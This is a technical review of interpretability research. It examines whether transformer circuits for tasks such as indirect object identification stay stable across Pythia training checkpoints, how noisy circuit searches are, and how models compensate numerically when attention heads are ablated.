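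The study covered five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and ran three searches per model for each of the five conditions, with new words each time, producing 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC, goes through the edges one by one and removes an edge if corrupting it changes the output by less than a set amount. When two routes can do the same job, removing one can make the other necessary, so a small difference in the prompts may determine which route survives.

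| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Benefit carried over to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than repeated circuits from the same band. The gap was statistically reliable in every model, but most of the difference between circuits from different bands also appeared between repeated circuits from the same band.

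The last column comes from a test in which Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one band. In Pythia-1.4b, the additional edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. The same number of random edges raised it by only 0.010. Edges that seemed specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common ones. Only 1–2% of the band-specific edges turned up in all three searches of their own band.

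Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Keeping only the edges found in all five was too strict and recovered just 14% in Pythia-1.4b. This can happen because two working circuits may not overlap, as in the OR network, where {A} and {B} both work but have no node in common.

In a test that did not use the circuits, Makou and colleagues also replaced the model's internal state at the last word with the state from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output matched the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

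The scoring method can hide these differences. Edge-level scoring keeps only the connections that the search selected, while source-level scoring keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. For the edges found in all five conditions, accuracy was higher under source-level scoring than under edge-level scoring, by 0.22 in Pythia-70m and 0.85 in Pythia-1.4b. A circuit that lacks most of the necessary connections can therefore look nearly complete under source-level scoring. Makou and colleagues note that Tigges and colleagues worked at the level of heads and did not test whether the variation they found affected the computation.

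To check that their test could detect different mechanisms, Makou and colleagues also trained ten small transformers to apply one of two rules, copying a token from the prompt or recalling a memorised pair, depending on the first token. Six of the transformers learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers confirmed by ablation that these six relied on attention heads for copying and MLP layers for recall. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Same-rule circuits also worked almost perfectly on each other's test prompts, whereas the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

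The results are good evidence that one copying mechanism can produce many different circuits, but they don't show that the circuits are interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found with more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller size of the circuits for common words. Their method also keeps or removes an edge at all word positions at once, so it could miss differences in where the model uses that edge.

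Makou and colleagues repeated the core tests on subject-verb agreement, one of the tasks that Tigges and colleagues followed through training. Between 94% and 99% of the benefit carried over between bands. Only Pythia-410m's circuits had a statistically reliable advantage on their own band (1.9 percentage points).

### Circuits that were not interchangeable

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) is less reassuring. It studied GPT-2 small on the IOI task and varied seven choices a researcher has to make, including the kind of ablation, the performance measure and the threshold. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that passed its threshold. Half of all pairs of circuits shared 4% of their edges or less. Of the two most common conclusions, one placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers and the other mainly in the late layers.

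Mahale then checked whether the circuits got the same sentences right, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

On average, two circuits agreed on 60.3% of sentences. Given their overall accuracies, they would agree on about 59.7% by chance, so kappa was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that these circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

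The circuits varied greatly in quality, though. They ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and about a third had only 10. Average accuracy rose with size from 51% to 95%, so the smallest circuits did little better than guessing between the two names. Two circuits that mostly guess will have a kappa near zero whatever the model does. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 among the largest circuits, but those agreed on 92% of sentences and disagreed only over a small number of errors. By contrast, every circuit that Makou and colleagues found in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

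Mahale's result therefore gives more reason to doubt comparisons between circuits from different papers than comparisons between checkpoints within one study, where the settings stay the same. Fixing the random seed, which selects the prompts, reduced disagreement between conclusions by less than 0.1 percentage points. But the circuits compared still differed in their other settings, so this small reduction does not show how much circuits would vary if only the prompts changed.

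Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons, few enough to test every subset, and replaced their values with those from a question about the first step alone, whose answer is Simba. Across three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing random neurons never had this effect.

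Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In many cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer:

| Model | Questions where the full group changed the answer | Questions where separate subsets also did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
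| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

The alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the original logit difference was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it was higher. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs another test. The experiment also tested ways of pushing a model towards a wrong answer, and the neurons that can do this are not necessarily the ones that produce the right answer. If attention heads follow the same pattern, circuits would be least well determined early in training, when the model has only just learned the task and its logit differences are small.

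### A noise floor for turnover

To interpret the overlap between circuits from different checkpoints, we need to know how much circuits found in the same checkpoint overlap. A researcher can estimate this baseline by drawing several sets of prompts from the same templates and using each set to search for a circuit in one checkpoint.

Suppose repeated searches on the same checkpoint find circuits with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.70, and circuits from two different checkpoints have a similarity of 0.65. If each circuit has 100 edges, the repeats share about 82 and the circuits from different checkpoints share about 79. About 21 edges in the earlier checkpoint's circuit are therefore missing from the later one, but we would expect about 18 to differ even if the model had not changed, and the other three may be chance. If the similarity between checkpoints were 0.30, their circuits would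 share only about 46 edges, and the search procedure would be unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Repeated runs of EAP-IG on the same checkpoint need fresh prompts. EAP-IG returns the same circuit when the weights and prompts are identical, so the similarity would be 1 and wouldn't show how much the circuit varies with the choice of prompts. The comparison between checkpoints should also use fresh prompts. Otherwise, the shared prompts could make the circuits from two checkpoints look more alike than the circuits from repeated runs on one checkpoint, even if the model had changed somewhat.

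A noise floor from one study can't simply be applied to another. Makou and colleagues measured floors ranging from 0.795 in Pythia-70m to 0.385 in Pythia-1.4b. These figures are for the edges of copying circuits found with ACDC, whereas Tigges and colleagues mainly compared the nodes of circuits found with EAP-IG. Two circuits can contain the same heads and connect them differently, so node overlap may be less noisy. The floor could also change during training, which is a reason to measure it at several checkpoints.

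An overlap reliably below the floor would be evidence that the model had changed, but not that it had begun to solve the task differently. The frequency bands produced a reliable gap even though the model was copying in the same way. Makou and colleagues therefore recommend testing each circuit under the other conditions, including at other stages of training. For two checkpoints, this could mean keeping only the edges found at the earlier one when running the later model. If the earlier circuit still passed the faithfulness threshold, it would still work, and the new edges in the later circuit would not be evidence that the model had lost it. Makou and colleagues leave Pythia's training checkpoints for future work.

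### Why role scores are less exposed

A head's place in a circuit depends partly on the other heads. If two heads can both copy the right name, a search may keep one and discard the other. The copy score avoids this problem because it is computed from each head's own matrices. If A and B in the OR network were copying heads, both would score highly at both checkpoints, whichever one the search returned.

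The changes in individual heads of Pythia-160m are therefore better evidence of turnover than a drop in Jaccard similarity. Head (4,6) stopped passing the copying test, and a circuit search could not have caused that by picking a different head. Nor could it have caused the changes in the succession scores of (5,9) and (11,0). These scores do not depend on a threshold for circuit membership, though they can still shift when the embedding or the first MLP layer changes.

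Researchers lose this protection when they add up the scores of all heads in a circuit, as Tigges and colleagues did to follow each role over time. If two heads each score 0.8 and the search drops one, the total falls from 1.6 to 0.8 even though neither head has changed. Adding up the scores of all heads in the model would avoid this, but it would include heads that the task does not use.

The heads with recognisable roles also seem to belong to the circuit more consistently. Makou and colleagues found that all the induction heads in Pythia-1b, and seven of the eight in Pythia-410m, belonged to the core shared by all five conditions. Edges that appeared in only some conditions were more likely to involve heads that attend mainly to the first token or spread their attention widely. Much of the noise in circuit membership may therefore come from heads that no role score would identify.

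## Testing whether the algorithm stayed the same

A role score measures a single head, so it can show that head (4,6) in Pythia-160m stopped copying names, but not whether the model still found the repeated name, suppressed it and copied the other one. To test this, Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit at the end of training, defined a measure for each of its three steps, and calculated those measures at earlier checkpoints.

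### The IOI circuit in Pythia-160m

In the first stage, they followed Wang and colleagues' method, using path patching to work backwards from the logits. The circuit in Pythia-160m has the same three steps as the one in GPT-2 small, but some roles differ.

| Role | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160m, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | (0,1), (0,10), (3,0) | None |
| Previous-token | (2,2), (4,11) | (2,6) |
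| Induction | (5,5), (5,8), (5,9), (6,9) | (4,6), (4,11), (5,0) |
| S-inhibition | (7,3), (7,9), (8,6), (8,10) | (6,6), (7,2), (7,9) |
| Name-mover | (9,6), (9,9), (10,0) | (8,2), (8,10), (9,4), (10,7) |
| Copy-suppression, helps | None | (8,9) |
| Negative heads, hurt | (10,7), (11,10) | (9,1), (9,5) |

The table leaves out GPT-2 small's eight backup name-movers, a class that Tigges and colleagues do not list for Pythia-160m. Any head label that appears in both columns does so by coincidence. For example, head (10,7) copies the right name in Pythia-160m but lowers that name's score in GPT-2 small.

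Unlike Pythia-160m, the larger Pythia models use duplicate-token heads as well as induction heads. Head (4,6) is one of the induction heads in Pythia-160m, so it was still part of the circuit at the end of training, long after it stopped passing the test for a name-mover.

The effect of copy suppression differs more. In GPT-2 small it lowers the score of "Mary", the right answer, whereas head (8,9) of Pythia-160m lowers the score of "John". *Copying Before Suppression* found the same head by a different method. In the fully trained model, the researchers replaced each head's output in turn with its average and looked for the replacement that did the most damage. They repeated this in two larger models.

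| Model | Most important head | Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Prompts still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | (8,9) | 3.79 | 1.13 | 78% |
| Pythia-410m | (12,12) | 3.09 | 1.34 | 90% |
| Pythia-1b | (11,0) | 3.23 | 1.63 | 99% |

All three heads attend to the second "John" and lower its logit, so a good part of these models' preference for "Mary" comes from suppressing "John". But Tigges and colleagues also list a second copy-suppression head in Pythia-160m, (9,5), which hurts performance.

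Whether suppression helps or hurts may depend on the training run as much as on whether the model is from the Pythia or GPT-2 family. *Copying Before Suppression* also covers two GPT-2 models that a Stanford group trained independently of OpenAI. Replacing the main suppressing head lowered the logit difference by 1.93 in one and 1.51 in the other, so suppression helped in both.

### One ratio for each step

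For the second stage, Tigges and colleagues needed measures that did not name particular heads. They chose three ratios, one for each set of connections in the circuit. Let $d(h \to R)$ be the change in the logit difference when path patching alters the signal from head $h$ to a receiver $R$. The ratios are

$$r_1 = \frac{\sum_{h \in O} |d(h \to \text{logits})|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |d(h \to \text{logits})|}$$

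$$r_2 = \frac{\sum_{h \in S} |d(h \to N)|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |d(h \to N)|}$$

$$r_3 = \frac{\sum_{h \in D} |d(h \to S)|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |d(h \to S)|}$$

Here $O$ is the set of classified output heads (name-movers, negative name-movers and copy-suppression heads), $N$ the name-movers, $S$ the S-inhibition heads, and $D$ the induction and duplicate-token heads. Each ratio measures what share of the influence on a receiver comes from heads with the expected role. The algorithm's steps run in order from $r_3$ to $r_1$, but the researchers calculated the ratios in the opposite order because they had to identify the name-movers before looking for the heads that influence them.

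The tests for membership become looser towards the input:

- **Output heads.** A name-mover needs a copy score above 10%, and a copy-suppression head needs a copy-suppression score above 10%.
- **S-inhibition heads.** The researchers ablated the positional part of a head's signal and kept the part that identifies the name. A head qualified if this lowered the logit difference through the name-movers, made the name-movers attend less to "Mary" and made them attend more to "John".
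- **Induction and duplicate-token heads.** A head needs an above-average score on either of the two tests. The researchers also looked at its attention pattern by hand.

The paper's descriptions of this procedure do not fully agree. The main text lists the copy-suppression score as the test for name-movers, but this appears to be a mistake because the appendix uses the copy score. The main text also counts only heads whose ablation lowers the logit difference. This would exclude negative heads, but the appendix counts them and the diagram of the final circuit includes two.

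The denominator is also unclear. In the appendix and the workshop version of the paper, Tigges and colleagues divide by the summed direct effects of all connections into the same receiver, which fits the formulas above. In the later main text, they instead divide by the effect of ablating all the upstream components together. The two denominators can differ a lot if either of two heads can do a job alone, because each head then adds zero to the sum, while ablating both together might remove most of the logit difference.

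In the published plot of copy-suppression scores for Pythia-160m, the axis labels stop at 0.006, far below the threshold of 0.1. Unless the plot uses a different scale, (8,9) would not qualify as a copy-suppression head.

### A replaced head and an unchanged ratio

An invented example shows how $r_1$ behaves when one name-mover replaces another. Positive numbers mean that a head raises the logit difference.

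| Head | Effect at checkpoint 1 | Role at checkpoint 1 | Effect at checkpoint 2 | Role at checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | Name-mover | 0.1 | None |
| B | 0.1 | None | 1.6 | Name-mover |
| C | 0.9 | Copy-suppression | 0.9 | Copy-suppression |
| E | −0.4 | Negative name-mover | −0.3 | Negative name-mover |
| All others, absolute total | 0.6 | None | 0.6 | None |

At the first checkpoint, the classified heads are A, C and E:

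$$r_1 = \frac{1.5 + 0.9 + 0.4}{1.5 + 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.6} = \frac{2.8}{3.5} = 0.80$$

At the second, they are B, C and E:

$$r_1 = \frac{1.6 + 0.9 + 0.3}{0.1 + 1.6 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6} = \frac{2.8}{3.5} = 0.80$$

The two lists of classified heads have a Jaccard similarity of only 2/4, or 0.5, but the ratio is the same. It doesn't matter which head copies the name, as long as its copy score is high enough.

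The ratio can still fall. Suppose B had reached an effect of 1.6 in some other way and had a copy score of 3%. It would then count as unclassified, and the ratio at the second checkpoint would be 1.2/3.5, or 0.34. Tigges and colleagues relied on this property, expecting the corresponding ratio to drop if heads that fit none of the known roles took over part of the work.

The numbers also depend on whether we follow the main text or the appendix. The main text implies leaving out negative heads, which gives 2.4/3.5 (0.69) at the first checkpoint and 2.5/3.5 (0.71) at the second.

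### What the ratios showed

Tigges and colleagues applied the three ratios to Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They tested every checkpoint of Pythia-160m after the circuit had formed, and about a third of the available checkpoints for the larger models. They left out Pythia-70m because it does not learn the task, and the 6.9 and 12 billion parameter models because of the compute they required.

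No ratio shifted sharply in any model. The ratios were generally above 50%, and the one for the output heads was above 70%. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the algorithm stayed stable while the heads carrying it out changed. They judged this from the curves and did not say in advance how large a change would count as a different algorithm.

These results are evidence that the models did not start to solve the task mainly through heads with unfamiliar behaviour, because at least one of the curves should have dropped if they had. The similar scores across sizes also suggest that the analysis of Pythia-160m applies reasonably well to a model with more than 17 times as many parameters.

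The published curves, however, start somewhere between 20 and 30 billion tokens, although name-movers had formed by about 8 billion. Head (4,6) stopped passing the copying test at about 30 billion tokens, so the clearest loss of a role in the IOI circuit falls at the beginning of the curves. The exchange between successor heads (5,9) and (11,0) came late enough to fall within the period covered, but it concerns the greater-than task, for which the researchers calculated no such ratios. So neither of the two best-known examples of turnover in Pythia-160m has a good before-and-after test of the algorithm. The membership of the IOI circuit did keep changing during the period covered, but some of these changes may come from the search procedure.

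Part of the stability may also come from a head that was never replaced. *Copying Before Suppression* identified head (8,9) at the end of training and measured the same head at earlier checkpoints, without choosing a new one each time.

| Training step | Tokens seen (billions) | Attention to the second "John" | Direct contribution to the logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
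| 2,000 | 4 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 0.85 | −1.34 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.69 | −4.59 |
| 143,000 | 300 | 0.93 | −6.22 |

Head (8,9) was already strongly lowering the score of "John" by 10 billion tokens, before the published curves begin, and it was still doing so at the end of training. These measurements do not cover the long period in between, but they suggest that one of the most important output heads kept its role throughout. In that case, the first ratio would be fairly steady even if few of the other heads had successfully replaced one another.

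### Changes that the ratios would miss

Tigges and colleagues reclassify the heads at every checkpoint, so their test deliberately allows one head to replace another. That is reasonable for a test of the algorithm, but it makes the result depend heavily on the classification, and some of the thresholds are low. In GPT-2 small, name-movers had copy scores above 95%, and the average head scored below 20%. If Pythia is similar, a threshold of 10% may not separate name-movers from ordinary heads. A head that copies one name in eight would pass, and its whole effect would be included in the numerator. Tigges and colleagues report that a small set of heads met the thresholds and accounted for most of the direct effect. This is reassuring about the model they analysed, but it doesn't show how the set varied between checkpoints.

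An above-average induction score is an even weaker requirement, because most heads score close to zero and the average is therefore low. If 6 of 144 heads scored 0.8 and the other 138 scored 0.02, the average would be about 0.05, and a head that scored 0.06 would pass. Heads can also qualify with an above-average duplicate-token score. If a fifth of heads were above average on induction and an independent fifth on duplicate tokens, 36% would pass at least one test. A random selection of that size would account for about 36% of the total effect, so a score slightly above 50% for this step would be only modest support. Checking attention patterns by hand should remove some false matches, but other researchers may judge the patterns differently.

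Researchers could get a useful baseline by shuffling the role labels among the heads and recalculating each ratio. This would show how high the ratio would be if the roles were unrelated to the effects. They could also apply the test to a model known to solve the task differently. The published results include neither comparison.

Because the ratio uses absolute values, it also misses changes in the sign of a head's effect. In the invented example, if B copied "John" instead of "Mary" at the second checkpoint, its effect would be −1.6 instead of 1.6. The ratio would still be 0.80, although the head would now be pushing the model away from the right answer. A reversal this large would show up in the model's performance, which Tigges and colleagues tracked separately, but a smaller one might not if another head became more helpful at the same time.

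Effects in these models can change sign. *Copying Before Suppression* describes an experiment that replaces the internal state of Pythia-160m at the second "John" with the state from a prompt in which another name appears there. At step 2,000, when the model still preferred the wrong name, this raised the logit difference by 0.95. At the end of training, it lowered the logit difference by 4.12. The information that was replaced was therefore harmful at step 2,000 but essential by the end of training. The experiment compares only these two checkpoints, so it doesn't show when the sign changed or whether this happened before the curves begin. Because the sign can change, a measure of an effect's size should also include its direction.

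The ratios also pool roles that do different things. The first combines copying heads, which raise "Mary", with suppression heads, which lower "John". Suppose copying contributes 2.0 and suppression 0.5 at one checkpoint, the two values are swapped at a later one, and unclassified heads contribute 0.5 at both. The ratio would be 2.5/3.0, or 0.83, at both checkpoints, even though the model had gone from mostly promoting the right name to mostly suppressing the wrong one. The third ratio combines induction heads with duplicate-token heads, so a model could switch between these two ways of detecting repetition without changing the ratio. Plotting each role separately would reveal both kinds of shift.

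Two parts of the circuit have no ratio. One is the connection from the previous-token head to the induction heads, which the induction heads need to find the repeated name. The other is the route that leads (8,9) to attend to the second "John". Tigges and colleagues found that the name-movers use the signal from the S-inhibition heads but the copy-suppression heads do not. *Copying Before Suppression* reports that replacing the output of the first MLP layer with its output for a prompt without a repeated name reduced the attention of (8,9) to the second "John" from 0.93 to 0.68. Almost none of this effect passed directly from the MLP layer to the head, so it must have gone through components in between, which the paper does not identify. A change in those components during training would not appear in any of the three curves.

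The choice of checkpoints may also favour stability. Tigges and colleagues tested only checkpoints after the circuit had emerged, which they define as those where all the component types appear. This could mean that they required every type at each checkpoint, or that they used every checkpoint after the first complete circuit. The first method would leave out any later checkpoint at which, for instance, no head qualified as an S-inhibition head, even though such a checkpoint would be strong evidence that the algorithm had changed. The second would avoid this problem. The definition can't literally mean every type, because Pythia-160m never has duplicate-token heads.

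### High shares at each step

Even a high score for every step would not show that the three steps account for most of the model's performance. Suppose the ratios are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. If influence simply multiplied along the chain, the share that ran through classified heads from beginning to end would be

$$0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.175$$

The real figure could be quite different, because effects do not combine this simply and the copy-suppression heads do not depend on the S-inhibition heads. But with scores of 50%, many other routes could also contribute, and those routes could change while the known ones kept the same share.

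A result for GPT-2 small suggests that this is a practical concern. Variengien, who helped work out the original IOI circuit, later tested it with causal scrubbing, a method that replaces every signal an explanation treats as irrelevant with a signal from another prompt. Inside the circuit, the test preserved only the direct interactions between heads. The logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22% of its original value, compared with the 87% it kept in the earlier faithfulness test. The results were noisy, with a spread of 64 percentage points around that 22%. Variengien's best guess was that the circuit was still one of the best small sets of routes to examine, but that many other routes also matter and are hard to describe briefly.

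Tigges and colleagues calculated ratios showing that heads with familiar roles kept a fairly constant share of the influence at three places in the network, but they did not test across checkpoints whether the algorithm's steps were enough on their own. That would require removing the other routes at every checkpoint and checking whether the model could still choose the right name.

### Other tasks and other models

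The evidence for a stable algorithm comes from one task in one family of models. Tigges and colleagues chose IOI because it had the most thoroughly described circuit. They caution that small models can perform only a narrow range of tasks, and that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms and show different trends. The Pythia models also share an architecture and a training setup, so the stability could be particular to them. In the workshop version, they add that developers often fine-tune open models after pretraining, which could change the mechanisms in other ways. However, they cite earlier small-scale work that suggests otherwise.

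Later research has extended parts of the analysis, but apparently no published study has applied the three ratios to another task or model family. *Copying Before Suppression* comes closest, since it follows the same task through training in Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo. It supports the importance of suppression in the trained models, but it focuses on how the ability develops and does not measure each step's share over the rest of training. Its detailed account of copying and suppression covers only three Pythia models, and the researchers do not assume that the other models share the same circuit.

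*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) extends the IOI analysis to two architecture families. This is evidence about whether different models solve the task alike, but not about whether one model keeps its algorithm as training continues. Xu compared checkpoints in three models, but studied induction on random tokens, a single operation that makes up only part of the IOI algorithm. Makou and colleagues used transfer tests, which don't require labeling the heads first, but only on fully trained models.

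Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also broaden the finding, summarising it as showing that high-level mechanisms are consistent while the specific neurons involved fluctuate. Tigges and colleagues tracked attention heads and whole MLP layers, not individual neurons, and IOI was the only task on which they tested whether the mechanism stayed consistent. For greater-than, the task with the late exchange of successor heads, nobody seems to have checked whether the steps stayed the same after (5,9) lost its role.

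## How a model compensates when a head is removed

Tigges and colleagues suggested self-repair as one reason why performance held steady while heads changed roles. In self-repair, later components change what they contribute after researchers ablate an earlier one. This happens within a single forward pass, while the weights stay fixed, so it may not explain how heads replace one another over thousands of training steps.

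A model can also still give the right answer without a head when no other component changes. Suppose three heads each add 1 to the logit difference. If we remove one, the logit difference falls from 3 to 2, but the model has spare capacity and still prefers the right answer because the other two heads contribute as before. If a fourth head then went from adding nothing to adding 0.8, the logit difference would be 2.8, and the extra 0.8 would be self-repair. A head that went from subtracting 1 to subtracting 0.2 would offset the loss by the same amount. The model gives the right answer in all these cases, so researchers can't distinguish them by accuracy and have to measure each component's contribution before and after the ablation.

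### Backup name-movers in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking that they had found every name-mover in GPT-2 small. They mean-ablated the three they had found and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching on the ablated model to see which heads now had a direct effect on the answer. From the heads not already in another class, they picked the eight with the largest positive effects and called them backup name-movers.

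These backup heads behave differently from one another in the intact model. Heads (9,0), (10,1), (10,6) and (10,10) behave much like name-movers. Heads (10,2) and (11,9) attend equally to both names and copy both, (11,2) favours "John", and (9,7) attends to the second "John" and writes against it. The heads that contributed most after the ablation had mostly contributed a little before it. The negative name-movers also opposed the right answer less after the ablation, and (10,7) began to support it.

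Two of the eight backup heads, (9,0) and (9,7), could not have responded to the ablation. GPT-2 computes all the heads in a layer from the same input, and the three removed name-movers are either in the same layer as these two, (9,6) and (9,9), or in a later one, (10,0). The ablation therefore did not change the outputs of (9,0) and (9,7). Their effect on the logits could change only through later MLP layers and the final normalisation, so these two heads are closer to spare capacity than to self-repair.

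Other heads in the group seem to contribute more when some are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set the outputs of the three name-movers to zero, which lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28, or 11%. Removing the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. If the heads contributed independently, the damage would have equaled that sum.

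Gong and colleagues also tried to find the backup heads without using Wang and colleagues' list. They measured how much damage ablating each head did, first in the intact model and then with the name-movers removed, and ranked the heads by the increase. This ranking picked out the eight documented backup heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. The score fell to about 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the response was specific to the name-movers. When they removed the name-movers but held the heads they had found at their original outputs, the logit difference fell sharply, which is good evidence that changes in these heads had been protecting it.

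### The hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout had produced the backup behaviour. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which favours networks that still work when some parts are missing. However, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, although dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

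McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and followed the logit of the token that the model ranked first. They measured the importance of each attention and MLP layer in two ways:

- **Unembedding.** They multiplied the layer's output by the unembedding matrix, with the final normalisation held fixed. This gives approximately the layer's direct effect.
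- **Ablation.** They replaced the layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts and recorded the average change in the logit. This gives the total effect.

For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the unembedding measure suggested, and the two measures were only weakly correlated except in the last layers. Ablation should have done at least as much damage, because it removes the direct effect and may also deprive later layers of information they need.

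McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effect of every later layer. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this compensation the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the top-ranked token, and they lowered it less after the attention layer was ablated.

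Adding up the changes gives the total compensation:

$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{\text{later layers } l} \left( \text{DE}_l^{\text{ablated}} - \text{DE}_l^{\text{intact}} \right)$$

Here $\text{DE}_l$ is the direct effect of layer $l$. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, compensation restored about 70% of the drop in the logit. Ablating a layer that directly added 2 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.6.

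At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts. This figure measures how closely compensation tracked the loss, not how much of the loss it restored. Nearly all of the compensation at layer 23, the most regular in the study, came from MLP layers suppressing the token less, rather than from one attention layer replacing another.

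### Measuring the repair of a single head

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers and selected prompts to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5. If nothing else changed, ablating it would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. If it falls by 0.7 instead, the result is −0.2, which means that later components did worse without the head. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage.

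The definition correctly excludes spare capacity, because a component that contributes the same amount before and after does not affect $\Delta\text{logit}$. But it covers only repair of direct effects. A previous-token head that works entirely through induction heads has a direct effect of about zero. If another head fully replaced its function, the logit would not change, and the measured self-repair would also be about zero. The measure therefore suits heads near the output, such as name-movers, much better than heads that supply information to other heads.

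Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated the heads of Pythia-1b on a million tokens from the Pile and ran similar tests on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so the researchers often looked at the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was greatest. The model compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but only partly on average.

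The amount of repair also varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. For some heads in Pythia-410m, including one with substantial direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

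### Repair by the final normalisation

In Pythia models, only the final normalisation can respond to a change in the last layer's heads, yet Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for these heads too. The normalisation, called LayerNorm, divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. If an ablation shortens the stream, the model divides by a smaller factor $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer, the change in the logit is

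$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head directly adds 0.5, and ablating the head raises $S/S'$ to 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The rescaling offsets the other 0.19, even though no other head or neuron has changed its output.

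Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream because components often write in similar directions. If a head strongly supports the right token, other components probably do too, so removing the head removes part of a vector they all contribute to. For head (11,2) in Pythia-160m, on the tokens where its direct effect was greatest, $S/S'$ was above 1 in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation of another head in the last layer sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token.

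Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. They treat the figure as rough, partly because they count values below 0% as 0% and values above 100% as 100%. For example, values of 250%, 20%, −10% and −40% for four tokens would average 30% with this adjustment and 55% without it.

The paper also describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, but the calculation that Rushing and Nanda describe gives a share of the direct effect. If the direct effect is 0.5, total self-repair is 0.3, and rescaling restores 0.15, then rescaling accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

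### Components that oppose the answer less

Some components partly cancel what earlier ones have written, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron, reacting to the head, subtracts 0.7, leaving a net increase of 0.3. If we ablate the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1. Self-repair is therefore 0.7, although no component has taken over the head's work. Rushing and Nanda call this effect anti-erasure.

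Rushing and Nanda traced some of this repair to small groups of neurons. After they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160m, the neuron that contributed most to the repair had usually been lowering the correct token's logit and now lowered it less. In Llama-7B, they ablated head (30,8) on the tokens where it mattered most. In over 40% of cases, one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer repaired at least a tenth of the head's direct effect by itself.

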